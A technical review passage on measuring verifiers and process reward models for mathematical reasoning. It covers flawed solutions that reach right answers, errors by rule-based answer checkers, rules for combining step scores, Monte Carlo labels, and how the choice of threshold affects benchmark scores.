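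Wang and colleagues, whose definition allows minor slips, also had people check solutions by hand. The annotators looked for unjustified leaps to the answer, logical errors, miscalculations, and misunderstandings of a concept or of the problem. In one flawed solution, the model gave the sum of the cube root of 4, the cube root of 2 and 1 as about 3.318, when it is about 3.847. In another, the model simply assumed three values of an unknown function.

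The test set had 100 problems from MATH, 100 from Omni-MATH and 90 from AIME. For each problem, an outcome reward model (ORM) chose the best of 256 solutions. The share of right answers that came from flawed solutions again rose with difficulty, and it was higher for general models than for models specialised in mathematics. On AIME, the general model Llama-3.1-70B had a higher share than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because it skipped steps and made more logical errors. Sampling more solutions didn't help much, and the gap between accuracy scored by final answer and accuracy scored by hand persisted at every number of samples.

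*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. Fourteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models, attempted 150 new problems, and 996 of the 2,100 solutions had right answers. Of these, 66 (6.6 percent) scored 3 or less out of 10 for their reasoning. That counts only solutions with serious failures, and many more may contain a wrong step. Gemini 3 Pro marked each step as valid or not by comparing it with a short list of essential steps written by people. The score is ten times the share of valid steps, minus up to 3 points for being much longer or shorter than the reference and up to 5 for an early first error. A ten-step solution of the expected length whose only wrong step is the first would therefore get 4, which is above the cut-off. The scores are also rough, as their correlation with human scores is 0.64.

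The most striking disagreement concerns MATH. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare solutions to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, with reference solutions. They call the rate of mismatches between the answer and the reasoning "extremely low" for every model they tested. They attribute this to the large number of possible answers to a mathematics problem, which makes a model unlikely to reach the right one by invalid reasoning. A model can guess when it only has to say which of two responses is better. On that task, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice but gave a flawed critique 26.1 percent of the time, compared with 44.2 percent for the worst model they mention.

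Neither the number of possible answers nor the difficulty of the problems can explain why ProcessBench has a rate of 18.8 percent on problems from the same source. Three other differences probably matter. ProcessBench deliberately avoided taking too many solutions from the strongest models. Its annotators also counted missing justifications as errors when they affected a solution's validity. Finally, ProcessBench used several experts to judge each solution, whereas the MATH-500 test relied on one model, and models can miss flaws when the answer is right. Wang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o, then a leading model, did poorly at spotting such flaws. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes.

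### Current models

The best figure for models from 2026 comes from the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 24 (15.6 percent) were flawed. The figure is uncertain because the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24, and all the solutions come from only 79 questions.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to count defects in nemotron-3-super's solutions to problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Nemotron-3-super answered 80 percent of the problems correctly. Its right-answer solutions had 0.99 defects on average, including 0.17 fatal ones, while its wrong-answer solutions had 4.86, including 2.31 fatal ones. By the panel's count, then, at most 17 percent of the right-answer solutions had a fatal defect, because each solution that had any would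 add at least one to the total.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, report higher rates, but for a different fault. They look for solutions that replace an essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or searching for a number that fits. Across 3,528 solutions to competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam questions, a panel of models flagged the following shares of right-answer solutions:

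| Model | Flagged as shortcuts (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (an older model, for comparison) | 44.1 |

A shortcut needn't contain an error. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the problem is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. They count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But the matching product proves the answer, since a number has only one factorisation into primes, and a step-level verifier would have no faulty step to reject. These rates are therefore more relevant to whether a benchmark measures the intended skill than to whether a verifier should have rejected the solution.

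They also describe their rates as lower bounds, but this is doubtful. When experts labelled a sample of 300 solutions, the panel missed 39 percent of the shortcuts and flagged 17 percent of the clean solutions. About 35 percent of the sample were shortcuts, so misses outnumbered false alarms and the panel undercounted. At the same error rates, the panel would overcount in any set where shortcuts made up less than about 30 percent of solutions, because false alarms would outnumber misses.

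The effect of difficulty is easier to trust. Across all models, the panel flagged 2.2 percent of solutions to easy problems, 28.3 percent to competition problems and 37.4 percent to Humanity's Last Exam. For only the strongest current model in each family, the rates were 2.2, 16.1 and 26.3 percent. On easy mathematics, the rate was 0.5 percent, which fits the MATH-500 result. The form of the answer may also matter. PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark whose answers are often formulas, had a rate of 16 percent, compared with 42 percent for the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers are easier to search for than formulas, though they don't claim to have shown it.

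### When the answer label is wrong

In practice, an answer checker marks final answers as right or wrong, and it makes mistakes that the discussion above doesn't account for.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, which agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000. For solutions by a strong open model, the checkers had a precision of at least 0.99, so an answer they accepted was almost certainly right. Their average recall (the TPR) was lower, at 0.86 to 0.93, and fell to 0.78 on one dataset. They rejected correct answers such as 45° when the key had π/4. Recall was lower for stronger generators, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers. It was much lower on general science questions, at 0.35 to 0.58 according to Gupta and Joshi.

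A checker's settings matter as much as the choice of software. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. Two of them used the same library with different settings and disagreed on 49.9 percent of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. Trivial differences in whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93 percent of the failures in the library's default configuration. Models produce such rewrites less often than Xin's test does, so these percentages don't estimate how many answers a benchmark misgrades.

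Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. One of Xin's four configurations treated numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01 percent. Among the off-by-one answers for which it returned a verdict, it rejected all those with a reference below 10,000 and accepted all those with a reference of 10,000 or more. Ren and colleagues allowed a 5 percent difference for numerical answers, so they may have counted some wrong answers as right.

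A checker that rejects right answers makes a verifier's false positive rate look higher than it is. If a checker with a recall of 0.86 and no false acceptances labels the same 1,000 solutions, half of which have right answers, it marks 70 right answers as wrong. If verifier A accepts these at the same rate as other right answers, it accepts about 62 of them, which count as false positives. Its measured FPR rises from 50/500, or 10 percent, to about 112/570, or 20 percent. Its measured TPR stays at 0.88.

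The distortion is much larger with a strong generator. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 answers are right. The same checker marks 126 of these as wrong, which is more than the 100 answers that really are wrong. Verifier A's measured FPR is now 53 percent. A verifier that judged every answer correctly would have an even higher measured FPR, 56 percent, because it would accept all 126. As a real example of such mislabelling, Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5 percent were correct. A high false positive rate against a rule-based checker may therefore mean that the verifier is better than the checker, and the only way to find out is to read some of the disputed answers.

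The checker can also make the reverse error and accept a wrong answer, which raises the verifier's measured false negative rate. If the checker accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000, a verifier that correctly rejects the solution is given a false negative. Both kinds of error affect best-of-N results, because the same checker grades the solution the verifier chooses and decides which problems count towards pass@N. Majority voting has a related problem, since the software must treat "1/2" and "0.5" as the same answer when it counts votes.

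Researchers can use a language model to check answers instead. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) examines 168 cases in which a popular rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether two complex answers, such as matrices or piecewise functions, were equivalent. Human labels showed that o3 was right in 94 percent of them. But a language model may accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker had 10.4 percent false negatives and no false positives, while a language model had 16.2 percent false negatives and 33.6 percent false positives. Huang and colleagues combined the two methods by using a model to recheck only the answers that the rules had rejected. This raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98 percent in most of their tests.

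Even a perfect verifier can be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, all of which had faults such as incorrect reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes. In many cases, the model had solved the problem correctly and the reference was wrong. If a verifier accepted such a solution, the benchmark would count a false positive even though the reasoning and the answer were both correct.

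## Why do step-level and final-answer scores rank verifiers differently?

Researchers can turn the step scores of a process reward model (PRM) into one score for the whole solution in several ways. The product rule multiplies the step scores. The minimum rule takes the lowest one, on the view that a solution is only as good as its worst step. The last-score rule uses only the score on the final step.

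The rule can decide which solution wins. Suppose a PRM gives these scores to three solutions to the same problem:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.88 on each of six steps | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Q | 0.95, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| R | 0.90, 0.40, 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.97 |

The minimum rule selects P, the product rule selects Q, and the last-score rule selects R. The PRM's ProcessBench score doesn't depend on the rule, because that test uses the step scores directly.

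The same PRM can have different best-of-8 accuracy depending on how its step scores are combined and how solutions are divided into steps. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* reports tests of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on seven benchmarks with three generators. The PRM's average best-of-8 accuracy was 48.2 percent with the minimum rule and 43.8 percent with a rule that averages over the steps. Accuracy with the minimum rule rose to 49.9 percent when a language model divided the solutions into steps, instead of a simple rule such as splitting at line breaks.

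### How small error rates compound

With the minimum rule and a threshold, a verifier accepts a solution only if every step passes. Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 2 percent of correct steps, and its mistakes on different steps are independent. It accepts a sound ten-step solution with probability 0.98^10, or 82 percent, and a sound 30-step solution with probability 0.98^30, or 55 percent. So although it passes 98 percent of correct steps, it rejects almost half of the sound 30-step solutions.

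Now suppose a ten-step solution has one wrong step, and the verifier catches such errors 60 percent of the time. It accepts the solution only if it misses the error and raises no false alarm on the other nine steps, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.98^9, or 33 percent.

| | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions accepted (TPR) | 82% | 55% |
| Solutions with one wrong step accepted (FPR) | 33% | 22% |
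| J | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The extra length lowers both rates, but it lowers the TPR more, so J falls even though the verifier judges each step just as well as before. About a tenth of the verifier's rejections of flawed ten-step solutions are right only by luck, because it misses the real error and objects to a correct step instead. ProcessBench would count these as failures.

A verifier's mistakes aren't independent. A verifier that misreads some notation will flag it wherever it appears, so false alarms tend to cluster in the same solutions, and more correct solutions pass than the formula predicts. Longer solutions still give the verifier more chances to raise a false alarm.

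### What a Monte Carlo label measures

Many PRMs learn from Monte Carlo step labels, which depend on whether continuations from each step reach the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a label is a value estimate, a forecast of success from that point on, whereas a PRM is supposed to judge whether the step is correct. A model may recover from a wrong step by correcting the error or by making a second error that cancels it, as in the book problem. It may also fail after a correct step because the rest of the problem is too hard for it.

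Hard labeling marks a step correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeds. If each continuation has a 10 percent chance of success, the step is marked correct with probability 1 − 0.9^8, or 57 percent. This is true both for a wrong step from which the model occasionally recovers and for a correct step in a problem it can rarely solve, so both can get the same label. When Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight continuations to succeed, results got worse on both best-of-8 and ProcessBench.

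A forecast of success is still useful for choosing among solutions, and some researchers deliberately train models to make one. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains a reward model so that its score at every point in a response predicts its score at the end. In one example, a response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers gives 10 instead of 8. The score drops sharply at the mistake, then partly recovers as the later numbers turn out right. Nikulkov cautions that such scores capture "expected final outcome after continuation, not intrinsic prefix quality".

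An 8-billion-parameter version, trained on mathematics with only final-answer labels, had an average F1 of 44.9 on ProcessBench, the best of the outcome-trained models compared. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3. Size explains little of the gap, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 73.5.

### Three kinds of label, two rankings

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels with one trained on a language model's judgments of each step and one trained on human labels. The first two PRMs learned from the same solutions, so only their labels differed. All three used the product rule for best-of-8.

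| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two scores rank the three PRMs in opposite orders, but the gap is much larger on ProcessBench. The human-labelled PRM leads by 16.4 points there and trails by 1.0 on best-of-8, where about 0.7 of the deficit comes from Minerva Math, one of seven benchmarks. A fourth PRM, trained on a public set of Monte Carlo labels called Math-Shepherd, came last on both tests, with 64.3 on best-of-8 and 28.9 on ProcessBench. These results don't show that Monte Carlo labels are better for best-of-N, because best-of-8 hardly separates these PRMs.

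The results by difficulty fit the idea that Monte Carlo labels are forecasts. The PRM with Monte Carlo labels had the highest F1 of the three on GSM8K (74.0), where a model can usually finish a problem from a correct step, but the lowest on Omni-MATH (19.8). It accepted only 54.4 percent of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 86.3 percent for the human-labelled PRM.

Best-of-8 can hide a PRM's tendency to give low scores to every solution to a hard problem, because it uses only the order of the scores, which may still be right. On ProcessBench, a low score on a correct step counts as a false alarm.

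Zhang and colleagues also compared an outcome reward model (ORM) with a PRM, both with 72 billion parameters. To get step judgments from the ORM, they had it score the solution as it stood after each step.

| Test | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, 7B generator | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Best-of-8, 72B generator | 70.8 | 70.7 |
| Best-of-64, 7B generator | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| ProcessBench F1 | 38.9 | 78.3 |

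The ORM and the PRM are practically equal on best-of-8. The ORM's lead on best-of-64 depends on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The ORM got four more of them right than the PRM did, and without that benchmark the PRM would be ahead. On ProcessBench, the PRM scores twice as high as the ORM. That comparison is a little unfair to the ORM, which is normally used to score complete solutions, but several other PRMs scored lower than the ORM.

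### Right answers that a verifier should reject

ProcessBench includes 521 solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM found the wrong step in these solutions. They report a percentage for each of the four test sets and average them equally, which gives a quarter of the weight to just seven GSM8K solutions. Converted to counts, the results for four of their PRMs are:

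| PRM | Wrong step found (of 521) | Best-of-8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, Math-Shepherd labels | 19 | 64.3 |
| 7B, human labels | 174 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 290 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 342 | 69.3 |

Going from 19 to 174 detections is a large improvement in checking reasoning, but it comes with a gain of 0.6 points on best-of-8. In the comparison of three label types, the PRMs that caught more of these flawed solutions did worse on best-of-8, but this pattern doesn't hold across the table. The last two PRMs also learned from Monte Carlo labels, but only from solutions where a language model agreed about the location of the error. They did better both at catching flawed solutions and on best-of-8.

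### Scores that depend on the last step

With the minimum or product rule, the lowest step score has the most influence on a solution's overall score. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the PRMs they tested gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40 percent of solutions. In an eight-step solution, this would happen 12.5 percent of the time by chance. Since the last step usually states the final answer, they conclude that these PRMs have come to work more like ORMs because their developers optimised them for best-of-N.

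The training labels are another possible cause. At least three of the four learned from labels derived from final answers, so their scores may act as forecasts of success, which should drop at the end if a wrong answer appears there. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, found an extreme case when they trained a PRM on final-answer labels alone. They first used the highest error score in each solution as the prediction for the whole solution. The PRM soon gave meaningful scores only at the final step. At that step it had the entire solution as input and could predict the label without learning to judge the earlier steps. They solved this by using a weighted average of all the error scores, with more weight on the higher ones, so that every step had some influence.

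If Monte Carlo scores are forecasts, the last-score rule should suit them. The final forecast already takes the whole solution into account, and multiplying ten forecasts of the same event makes little sense. If scores are instead probabilities that individual steps are correct, the product or minimum makes more sense. Zhang and colleagues recommend the rules on this basis, but their own best-of-8 results are mixed:

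| PRM | Labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Math-Shepherd labels | Monte Carlo | **65.4** | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | **64.5** |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | **64.9** | 63.5 |
| 7B, human labels | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | **65.6** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo, filtered | 66.1 | **67.6** | 67.1 |

The last-score rule is best for one of the three PRMs with ordinary Monte Carlo labels and worst for the other two. It is also worst for the human-labelled PRM, as the argument implies. Switching the human-labelled PRM from the product to the minimum rule adds 0.7 points, which is most of the gap between it and the PRM with Monte Carlo labels in the earlier comparison. A different rule might also have helped the PRM with Monte Carlo labels, so this doesn't settle which is better. But a best-of-N score depends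 on both the PRM and the rule.

### Rejections that are right about the reasoning

*Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* compares two ways of using a reasoning model as a verifier. A step-based evaluator judges each step separately, while an outcome-based evaluator reads the whole solution and gives one verdict. The researchers tested both with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and compared the verdicts with the final answers. At both sizes, the step-based evaluators had higher precision but a lower true positive rate. The solutions they accepted were more likely to have right answers, but they also rejected more solutions with right answers.

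Some of those rejections were justified, as the hand check of 90 apparent false negatives found. All 90 came from the smaller step-based evaluator, and the researchers read the first step it had flagged in each:

| What the flagged step contained | Solutions | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An error that the solution never corrected | 32 | 35.6 |
| An error that a later step corrected | 8 | 8.9 |
| Correct reasoning | 21 | 23.3 |
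| A plan or a restatement of the problem | 17 | 18.9 |
| Text garbled by the division into steps | 12 | 13.3 |

Of the 90 flagged steps, 40 (44.4 percent) contained a real error. One problem was to find the slope of the line through the two points where two circles meet. Both circles pass through the origin, but the solution rejected the origin as an intersection point. It still reached the right answer, so the evaluator's correct objection counted as a false negative.

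The other 50 flagged steps were false alarms by either standard, so the evaluator was also too strict. These figures cover only solutions the evaluator rejected and come from a small 2025 model, so they don't show how often current verifiers do the same.

On best-of-8, the 32-billion-parameter step-based evaluator reached 50.3 percent and the outcome-based one 51.1. Choosing solutions by the average of the two evaluators' scores gave 52.0 percent. The outcome-based evaluator often gives several solutions nearly identical scores above 0.99, and the step scores can separate them. A two-stage version, which used step scores only to choose among solutions with outcome scores above 0.99, did almost as well as the average. Giving the step scores more than half the weight made results worse.

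The better evaluator also depended on the problem's difficulty. The outcome-based evaluator did better on hard problems, where few of the eight solutions have the right answer and rejecting one of them makes choosing a right answer much less likely. The step-based evaluator did better on easier problems, where it could be strict and still have plenty of right answers left.

### Two verifiers that change places

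The running example can show how a strict verifier scores worse on one standard and better on the other. Verifier B judges the same 1,000 solutions as verifier A, and its verdicts differ from A's only on flawed solutions with right answers.

| Group | Solutions | A accepts | B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 400 | 360 | 360 |
| Flawed, right answer | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Flawed, wrong answer | 500 | 50 | 50 |

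| | A, against answers | B, against answers | A, against reasoning | B, against reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.217 | 0.117 |
| Precision | 0.898 | 0.884 | 0.735 | 0.837 |
| J | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.683 | 0.783 |

Verifier A agrees with the answer key on 89 percent of the solutions and verifier B on 83 percent, so A ranks higher when scored by final answers. But B is better at judging the reasoning, because it accepts 60 fewer solutions with flawed reasoning and makes the same decisions as A about the sound ones.

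The size of the reversal depends on how common flawed solutions with right answers are. B's acceptance rate for them is 0.6 lower than A's. They make up 100 of the 500 solutions with right answers, so B's J against answers is lower by 0.6 × 100/500, or 0.12. They also make up 100 of the 600 flawed solutions, so B's J against reasoning is higher by 0.6 × 100/600, or 0.10. If they made up 3.5 percent of solutions with right answers, as in the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, B's J against answers would be only about 0.02 lower. At 51.8 percent, as in the Omni-MATH part, it would be 0.31 lower. Two verifiers are therefore most likely to swap ranks on hard problems, where a good verifier is also most useful.

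### The same disagreement in other tests

Song and colleagues compared PRMBench scores with best-of-8 accuracy for seven PRMs and found a Somers' D of −0.05, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The two rankings matched on about half of the 21 pairs of PRMs, as expected by chance. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had the highest PRMScore, 65.5, and a best-of-8 accuracy of 73.4 percent. Math-Shepherd-7B had the lowest PRMScore, 47.0, but a higher best-of-8 accuracy of 74.3 percent.

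Seven PRMs are too few for a firm conclusion, and the result depends heavily on Math-Shepherd-7B. Without it, the two tests order 9 of the remaining 15 pairs the same way. The best-of-8 results also vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.81 points compared with 6.40 for PRMScore, so small changes could reorder them. PRMScore also penalises a verifier for accepting redundant steps, which may not affect the answer.

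Jia and colleagues report step-level and final-answer scores for six PRMs trained in different ways on the same base model. None of the six was trained on human step labels.

| Training method | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LCA (their own) | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| PQM | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| ImplicitPRM | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 46.1 |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | 27.8 | 53.8 |

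The two worst methods on ProcessBench, SCAN and Math-Shepherd, rank second and third on best-of-N. Both use Monte Carlo labels, but so does OmegaPRM, which ranks last on best-of-N. Jia and colleagues' method leads on both tests. They chose one of its settings using the MATH part of ProcessBench, but it would still lead narrowly on the average of the other three parts.

### The case for final-answer scores

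Best-of-N directly tests a verifier that people will use to choose among answers. It uses solutions as a real generator writes them, and it penalises a misjudgment only if it changes the final choice. A higher step-level score doesn't guarantee better results in use. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, where they trained versions of one PRM on different labels. They tested each version on ProcessBench and in three uses: best-of-N, beam search (where the PRM selects which partial solutions the generator should continue) and reinforcement learning (where it supplies rewards).

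| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N (%) | Beam search (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 58.3 | 72.0 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| Final answers only | 56.2 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Both | 65.8 | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.4 |

The version trained only on step labels scores 2.1 points higher on ProcessBench than the one trained only on final-answer labels, but it does worse in all three uses, trailing by almost ten points on beam search. Someone choosing between them by ProcessBench score alone would have picked the less useful version. The comparison doesn't prove that one kind of label is better, because step labels are scarcer and the two versions may have learned from different amounts of data.

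Some errors also stop mattering. One of the 90 solutions in the hand check concerned a boy who divides pencils equally among three bags and wants to know the most he could have left over. An early step implies that the answer is one, and a later step corrects it to two. The minimum rule never forgives the first mistake. Gan and colleagues designed their PRM to allow for such repairs. For each step, it estimates a break probability (that the step spoils reasoning that was valid so far) and a repair probability (that it fixes reasoning that had gone wrong). If v is the probability that the reasoning is valid at a given point, then:

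new v = old v × (1 − break) + (1 − old v) × repair

Suppose v is 0.95 and the next step has a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0.1, so v falls to about 0.20. If a later step has a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of 0.9, v rises to 0.92. The minimum rule would score this solution 0.20, while Gan and colleagues use the final value, 0.92. When they removed the repair probability, results fell by 0.8 to 3.3 points on all four tests.

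### The case for step-level scores

Best-of-N scores often don't distinguish a good verifier from a mediocre one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B and the PRM with human labels both scored 64.9 on best-of-8, but they scored 26.6 and 56.5 on ProcessBench. The second was much better at finding where a solution goes wrong, which the best-of-8 scores didn't show. Step-level benchmarks also use a fixed set of solutions, so a verifier's score doesn't change with the generator or the number of samples.

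Final-answer scores are least informative when the reasoning matters for its own sake, as in a proof or a worked solution for students. In that case, 130 of the 490 solutions verifier A accepts would be flawed, compared with 70 of the 430 verifier B accepts. Scoring against the answer key can't show that difference, and it treats 80 of B's correct rejections as mistakes.

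## How does the choice of threshold change the result?

A verifier that returns scores accepts every solution at or above its threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add acceptances, so the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) both rise or stay the same. Suppose verifiers C and D score the same ten solutions, five correct and five incorrect:

| Verifier | Scores of the correct solutions | Scores of the incorrect solutions |
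|---|---|---|
| C | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.85, 0.55, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| D | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.15 | 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

Four different thresholds give these rates:

| Threshold | C, TPR | C, FPR | D, TPR | D, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

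A ROC curve plots these pairs for every possible threshold, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. It starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that the verifier accepts nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it accepts everything. On average, a verifier that scores at random follows the diagonal between those two points. Youden's index, J, is the height of a point above the diagonal. Verifier C's highest J is 0.6, at a threshold of 0.35, and verifier D's is 0.8, at a threshold of 0.70.

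The area under the curve summarises all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. Verifiers C and D each score the correct solution higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so both have an area of 0.84.

Verifiers C and D have the same area under the curve, but they trade off the two kinds of error differently. D can accept four of the five correct solutions without accepting any incorrect ones, while C can accept only two. To accept all five correct solutions, D has to accept four incorrect ones and C only two. The better choice depends on whether it is worse to accept an incorrect solution or reject a correct one.

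The area also doesn't show how well a verifier performs at the one threshold in use. Halving all of C's scores would keep them in the same order, so the area would still be 0.84. But the highest score would be 0.475, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject every solution.

### Thresholds on step scores

Thresholds work differently in ProcessBench, where the verifier has to identify the first wrong step. Suppose a process reward model (PRM) scores the four steps of a solution 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7, and the first error is in the third step. With a threshold of 0.7, it flags the second step first, which is too early. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags the third step and gets credit. With a threshold of 0.1, it flags nothing and accepts the solution.

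As the threshold drops, accuracy on flawed solutions can therefore rise and then fall, while accuracy on sound solutions never falls. A lower threshold sometimes improves both accuracies. It can't improve both rates on a ROC curve, because it never reduces the FPR. A PRM may accept more flawed solutions even when both of its ProcessBench accuracies rise.

### How researchers set the threshold

Many PRMs label each step as correct or incorrect, and picking the more probable of the two labels amounts to a threshold of 0.5. This makes sense if the score is the probability that the step is correct. It makes less sense for a PRM trained on Monte Carlo step labels, because a correct step in a hard problem may have less than a 50% chance of leading to the right answer.

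For PRMs that return only a score, researchers usually search for the threshold that gives the highest F1 on some set of labelled solutions. They differ in which set they use:

| Researchers | Solutions used to set the threshold | Included in the reported results? |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GSM8K part of ProcessBench | Yes |
| Nikulkov | GSM8K part of ProcessBench | Yes |
| Jia and colleagues | MATH part of ProcessBench | Yes |
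| Sun and colleagues | 40 solutions from each subject in LSR-Ben | No |

Jia and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of six PRMs, trained with three methods on two base models. One threshold was 0.5, and the other five were between 0.2 and 0.4. Using 0.5 for all six would have been too strict for most of them, at least by their F1 on MATH.

Choosing a threshold on test solutions inflates the score on those solutions, because the chosen threshold scores best partly by luck. Suppose two thresholds both have a true accuracy of 60 percent, and a researcher measures each on a separate set of 100 solutions. On average, the higher of the two scores will be almost 3 points above the true accuracy. Researchers normally measure all thresholds on the same solutions, which reduces the inflation, but they also try more than two thresholds, which increases it.

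The inflation also grows with the number of choices. Nikulkov followed the GSM8K procedure but chose a scoring method as well as a threshold. The methods were the change in the model's score over a step, the same change after mapping the scores to the range from 0 to 1, and the ratio of the mapped scores. Each model used the combination of scoring method and threshold that worked best for it on GSM8K.

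Nikulkov's model has the highest average F1 of the outcome-trained models over all four parts of the benchmark, 44.9, compared with 42.8 for one version of an earlier method called ImplicitPRM. Without GSM8K, the part used for tuning, Nikulkov's model averages 36.9, behind that version of ImplicitPRM at 37.8. The lead therefore depends on GSM8K, but this doesn't show that tuning produced it, because ImplicitPRM went through the same tuning.

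Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the threshold on 20 sound and 20 flawed solutions from each subject, which they left out of the test. These samples are very small, though. If a PRM's true accuracy on flawed solutions is 30 percent, its measured accuracy on 20 of them will typically be off by about 10 points, so the chosen threshold may be noticeably different from the best one.

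Their procedure also differs between PRMs. Five of the 13 PRMs return only scores, so they got a threshold fitted to each subject, while the others used their built-in verdicts. One of the five, VersaPRM, averaged 34.1 on LSR-Ben, compared with 26.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had no fitted thresholds. Some of that gap may come from the thresholds, although VersaPRM was also trained on subjects outside mathematics. Fitting isn't enough by itself to produce a high average, since three of the other four PRMs that received it had the lowest averages of all 13.

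### How much difference it makes

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect directly for two PRMs from a company called Skywork. They first used the threshold that was best on GSM8K, then gave each part of ProcessBench its own best threshold. These are the results for Skywork-PRM-7B, in percent except for F1:

| Test set | Threshold | Accuracy on flawed | Accuracy on sound | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
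| MATH | From GSM8K | 43.8 | 69.2 | 53.6 |
| MATH | Its own | 44.1 | 70.9 | 54.4 |
| OlympiadBench | From GSM8K | 17.9 | 31.9 | 22.9 |
| OlympiadBench | Its own | 18.9 | 48.1 | 27.1 |
| Omni-MATH | From GSM8K | 14.0 | 41.9 | 21.0 |
| Omni-MATH | Its own | 14.4 | 58.1 | 23.1 |

The PRM accepted about 55 more of the 339 sound OlympiadBench solutions, a gain of 16 points, when its threshold was chosen on OlympiadBench instead of GSM8K. Zheng and colleagues describe such results as an upper bound because they chose each threshold on the solutions they then tested. But luck can't account for a gain this large, so the GSM8K threshold was too strict for olympiad problems.

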